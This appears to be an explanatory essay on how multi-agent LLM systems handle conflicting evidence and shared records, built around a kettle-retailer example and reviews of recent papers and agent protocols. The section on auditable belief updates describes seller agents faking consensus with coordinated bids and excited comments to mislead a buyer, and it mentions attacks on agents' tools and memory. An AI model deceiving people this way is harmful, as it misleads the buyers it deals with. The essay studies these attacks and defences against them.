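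*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to keep conflicts open. Its method, MADAM-RAG, gives each retrieved document to a separate agent, which answers from that document alone. An aggregator model combines the answers and explains its choice. The agents read this explanation and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds.

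In the paper's example, the question is when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963, for the basketball player, another gives 1956, for a professor of the same name, and a third gives a false date, 1998. The best response includes both correct years and leaves out the false one. A store that allows only one birth year for "Michael Jordan" would have deleted a correct answer.

With Llama 3.3 70B, MADAM-RAG raised accuracy from 27.3% to 43.1% on questions where some documents contained false information, compared with one model reading all the documents at once. On questions with several right answers, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 58.2%. On a test that combined both problems and added irrelevant documents, it rose only from 32.6% to 34.4%. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right answer and no wrong one.

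Giving each document its own agent helps preserve a fact that appears in only one document. As the number of documents supporting one correct answer rose to three, the ordinary method increasingly dropped another correct answer that had only one, while MADAM-RAG mostly kept it. But false documents also get their own agents, and accuracy fell as the researchers added more false documents. DebateGraph's agents could at least see who had written each claim and how much evidence supported it.

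### Claims that clash without contradicting each other

Both methods look for different answers to the same question, but claims about different questions can also conflict. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026), four agents each estimated the chance that the largest American AI stock-market launch of 2026 would come from a different sector. Exactly one sector had to win, but the four estimates added up to 250%.

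In a smaller case at the retailer, a delivery of kettles could be late, and three agents could each use a different source to estimate the same probability.

| When the delivery arrives | Agent's estimate | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| This week | 50% | 43.3% |
| Next week | 40% | 33.3% |
| Later or never | 30% | 23.3% |
| Total | 120% | 100% |

Each estimate is sensible alone, but the three can't all be right. Suppose the retailer buys three insurance policies, each paying £100 in a different one of these cases, at the prices its estimates imply are fair. It pays £120 and gets back £100 whatever happens.

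Kotawala measures the error as the distance between the agents' list of probabilities and the nearest consistent list. When the probabilities should add up to 1, correcting them usually means subtracting an equal share of the excess from each. Here the excess is 0.2 across three probabilities, so each falls by 0.2/3, about 6.7 percentage points, and the distance is 0.2/√3, about 0.12.

Three obvious remedies that rely on language models did not reliably remove the error.

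| Remedy | Average distance | Cases still above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.214 | 86% |
| Give each agent search results | 0.283 | 87% |
| Show each agent the full list of outcomes | 0.066 | 53% |
| Have another model reconcile the estimates | 0.028 | 15% |
| Correct the numbers by arithmetic | 0 | 0% |

The tests of the search results and the full list used 30 harder cases with a starting distance of 0.260, so searching increased the distance only slightly. The reconciling model helped in most cases but made 7 of 100 worse. The comparison favours the arithmetic program because it was told which probabilities had to add up to 1, while the language models had to work that out. In a separate test, a stronger model that could keep questioning the other agents removed the error in all 200 cases, though it needed almost seven times as many calls.

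Arithmetic makes the estimates compatible, not accurate. If the truth is that the delivery will never arrive, 23.3% is even further off than 30%.

The kettle retailer's original problem has the same structure. The scheduled email and the empty warehouse are separate facts, so a shared record that only checks for conflicting values of the same fact won't detect a conflict. Someone has to link them, for example by making the email conditional on having more than 30 units in stock.

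### What each entry needs

A shared record can only show conflicts that reach it. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 numerical contradictions in collections of legal documents and asked agents to report any problems they found. When a lead agent had to delegate all the reading, its workers retrieved both conflicting figures in 68.7% of cases, but the lead received both in only 24.4%. The final report correctly flagged the conflict in 13.2% of cases, compared with 16.2% when one agent did everything.

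Workers left out most of the evidence when they summarised what they had read. If they entered figures directly into a shared record, software could compare the figures without relying on each worker to mention the right one.

An entry about the kettles could have these fields:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim, with units | 0 kettles in the main warehouse |
| Time the claim describes | 9:30 |
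| Time of entry | 9:31 |
| Original source | Warehouse database, version 8 |
| Who entered it | Stock agent |
| Status | Confirmed, disputed or replaced |
| Related entries | Discount email due at 10:00 |

The record should include both times because an old fact can enter it today, as the United Airlines article entered Google's index years after the bankruptcy. Recording the original source lets software count five reports based on one wiki page as a single piece of evidence. Bara found that software could not do this from the reports' wording.

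A shared record needs separate entries for corrections. In StateFuse, an agent can withdraw a single entry or every entry that makes the same claim, including copies that arrive later. The second option prevents an agent with an old email from adding the mistake again. But if the withdrawn claim is "40 kettles" with no time attached, StateFuse will also suppress a correct count of 40 after the next delivery.

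### Who keeps the record when agents have different owners

If all the agents belong to one company, that company can appoint a keeper. But suppose the supplier's agent reports delivering 40 kettles on Tuesday and the retailer's agent reports that none arrived. Neither company wants the other to decide which claim to accept. They could use a central keeper, exchange signed claims that each agent judges for itself, or take a vote among several sources.

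| | Central keeper | Signed and dated claims | Vote among sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Someone has to run it, and agents wait for its decisions | Each owner manages keys, and each agent weighs the evidence | Several sources for every fact |
| Whom the owners must trust | The keeper and its rules | Whoever confirms which key belongs to whom, and each source to be honest | Most of the sources, and their independence |
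| How it fails | One bad rule or break-in misleads everyone, and an outage stops all decisions | Agents reach different conclusions, or someone steals a key | Copies of one error outvote the truth |

A recent design for a central keeper makes the choice of rules concrete. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use ordinary code to give each claim a score:

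score = (recency + evidence + trust)/3

Each part of a claim's score runs from 0 to 1. Recency halves after a set period, 24 hours by default. A signed database record gets 0.90 for evidence, and an agent's unsupported statement gets 0.30. Trust starts at 0.5 and depends on the agent's past accuracy on the same subject. If two scores differ by less than 0.05, the keeper leaves the old claim in force and stores the new one as a pending alternative.

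The default settings would not work for the kettle retailer. At 9:31, a signed reading of 40 from 9:00 scores 0.795, and a signed reading of 0 from 9:30 scores 0.800. The gap is too small to replace the old reading, so the record keeps 40. If recency halves every hour instead, the scores are 0.70 and 0.80, and the new reading replaces the old one. Without signed evidence, the new reading would score only 0.60, and the record would keep the outdated one. Somebody has to set these numbers separately for stock figures, which change in minutes, and supplier addresses, which change over years.

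In tests, this keeper made fewer bad replacements than a store that always accepts the latest claim, but it left more cases undecided, and those still have to be settled some other way. On 495 questions, the keeper chose a wrong answer over an available right one 4 times, compared with 54 for the store, but it decided only about 21% of cases, compared with 89%. On a larger artificial test, such errors made up 12.7% of the keeper's decided cases and 23.3% of the store's, but the keeper got only 39.9% of all cases right, compared with 56.8% for the store.

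The keeper's results also depended on how claims arrived. It gave the same result on every run when claims came in one at a time, but when several arrived together, the claim it treated as in force usually varied between runs. Two companies in a dispute might reasonably object to that inconsistency.

Signed claims avoid the need for a keeper. The supplier signs its delivery note, the retailer signs its warehouse scan, and neither can later deny or secretly alter what it sent. But the other company has to trust the signer's date unless an outside party adds its own timestamp. The agents can also still disagree after reading the same notes. The companies can reduce this by agreeing in advance which evidence counts, for example that a delivery is complete only when the retailer's warehouse signs for it.

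A vote adds a third source, such as the delivery company's tracking page. If the tracking page and the supplier's note both come from one barcode scan at the supplier's gate, the vote is 2 to 1 for "delivered", but the two votes are based on a single observation. An owner that can register unlimited agents can also create a majority. Byzantine procedures work only while the faulty participants stay below a set limit, so they offer no protection when one party controls the number of voters.

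For most dealings between companies, signed claims with an agreed rule for each type of decision seem the best starting point, with an outside record keeper only where the sums at stake justify the cost. The companies also need to record how the steps of a decision connect. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) gives the example of a buyer's agent discussing a substitute part with a supplier. If the proposal changes after someone has checked it, the record has to show that the check applied to the earlier version.

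### Auditable belief updates

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, want agents to keep a record of why they changed their minds. By "belief" they mean a stored claim that guides later actions, and they make no assumption that models believe things as people do. Each belief would come with five pieces of information:

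- how strongly the agent holds it
- how uncertain it is
- the evidence for it
- how reliable the source is
- how open it is to manipulation

Before an agent revises a belief, software compares the size of the change with the evidence for it. The software blocks a large change if little evidence supports it and it seems to come from pressure or emotional framing. For example, if the pricing agent tried to change its belief from "no kettles" to "plenty of kettles" because of an urgent message with no stock reading attached, the software would block the change.

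Agreement among agents can also be checked. Li, Wang and colleagues describe a seller whose agents bid against each other and post excited comments so that a buyer thinks the item is scarce. They call this manufactured consensus because the many voices add no new evidence. Their design gives a group less influence when its sources overlap, its evidence is thin, its members seem to coordinate, or its support comes from a single cluster of agents.

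A prototype cut unsafe responses from 67.9% to 8.2% in 1,013 cases of deception involving images, and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones. In 400 tests of attacks on agents' tools and memory, agents chose a harmful tool 6.5% of the time without the check and never with it. These results are encouraging for security, but the tests did not measure whether honest agents with different information reached the right answer. The check on group agreement would help most with that, and it relies on knowing which sources are independent.

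The proposal has acknowledged drawbacks. An extra layer can introduce errors or block legitimate changes. Information about which of a person's beliefs are easy to manipulate would also help a manipulator. A retailer recording stock figures could omit that information and still keep the evidence, source and reason for each change.

### What current protocols provide

Agent protocols supply some of the necessary fields but leave disputes to whoever builds the application. The Model Context Protocol (2025) lets a server attach three optional hints to a resource: its intended audience, its importance and when it last changed. A 2026 draft keeps all three. The time of the last change is useful, but it may differ from the time when a fact was true. According to *InterSAGE* (2026), the core protocol also has no built-in identity for agents and no way for two agents to verify each other.

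Agents use the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol to find each other, exchange messages and delegate tasks. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) relies on A2A for negotiation but notes that its specification does not define how to resolve conflicts or reach consensus. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) compared five protocols, including A2A, and found that none provides for voting or for preserving a minority's dissent.

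Standards for provenance exist outside these protocols. The World Wide Web Consortium, the web's standards body, published a general format called PROV in 2013. It describes what a piece of data came from, which activity produced it and who was responsible, but gives no rule for choosing between two claims. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a plan for automated research, still lists the provenance of decisions between agents as an open problem.

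The gap matters less inside one company, which can add its own fields and rules. Two companies whose agents use the same protocol still have to agree separately on what counts as proof of delivery.

### Which kettle facts to settle before acting

The retailer needs to settle a fact only when an action depends on it and a mistake would be expensive to undo. Suppose the database shows 40 kettles and a camera shows an empty shelf.

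| Action | What to settle first | What can stay disputed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the product page for an hour | Nothing | The exact stock | Stock agent |
| Order more kettles, with free cancellation | Whether another agent has already ordered | The exact stock | Purchasing agent |
| Send the discount email | Whether more than 30 kettles are available | Why the database and camera differ | Software if the sources agree, otherwise a person |
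| Pay the supplier for a disputed delivery | Whether the kettles arrived | Who misplaced them, if payment doesn't depend on it | People at both companies |

A rough calculation shows when to send someone to look at the shelf. Suppose the email earns £500 if the kettles are there and costs £2,000 in refunds and lost goodwill if they aren't, while a reliable check costs £10. Let *p* be the probability that the kettles are there. Checking is better than sending the email immediately if

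(1 − *p*) × £2,000 > £10

which is true whenever *p* is below 99.5%. Checking is better than cancelling the email if *p* × £500 is more than £10, so whenever *p* is above 2%. For almost any real disagreement between the database and the camera, the retailer should pay for the check. If the action were closing a page for an hour, a mistake might cost £5 and nobody should walk to the shelf.

People can't check everything, so software has to choose which cases to send them. Kotawala's measure is one way to do this for probabilities. In a test on bets, a threshold of 0.15 flagged a quarter of the cases and caught 91% of the most harmful ones. A contradiction between stock figures needs a simpler rule, such as holding any email when the latest counts fall on different sides of 30.

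A person should also settle disputes about authority rather than facts, as when the agents rewriting one program had incompatible orders. Agents can't learn from a stock reading whether the retailer would rather disappoint customers or lose sales. The record should include the decision, who made it, when and why, along with the rejected claim in case the person was wrong.
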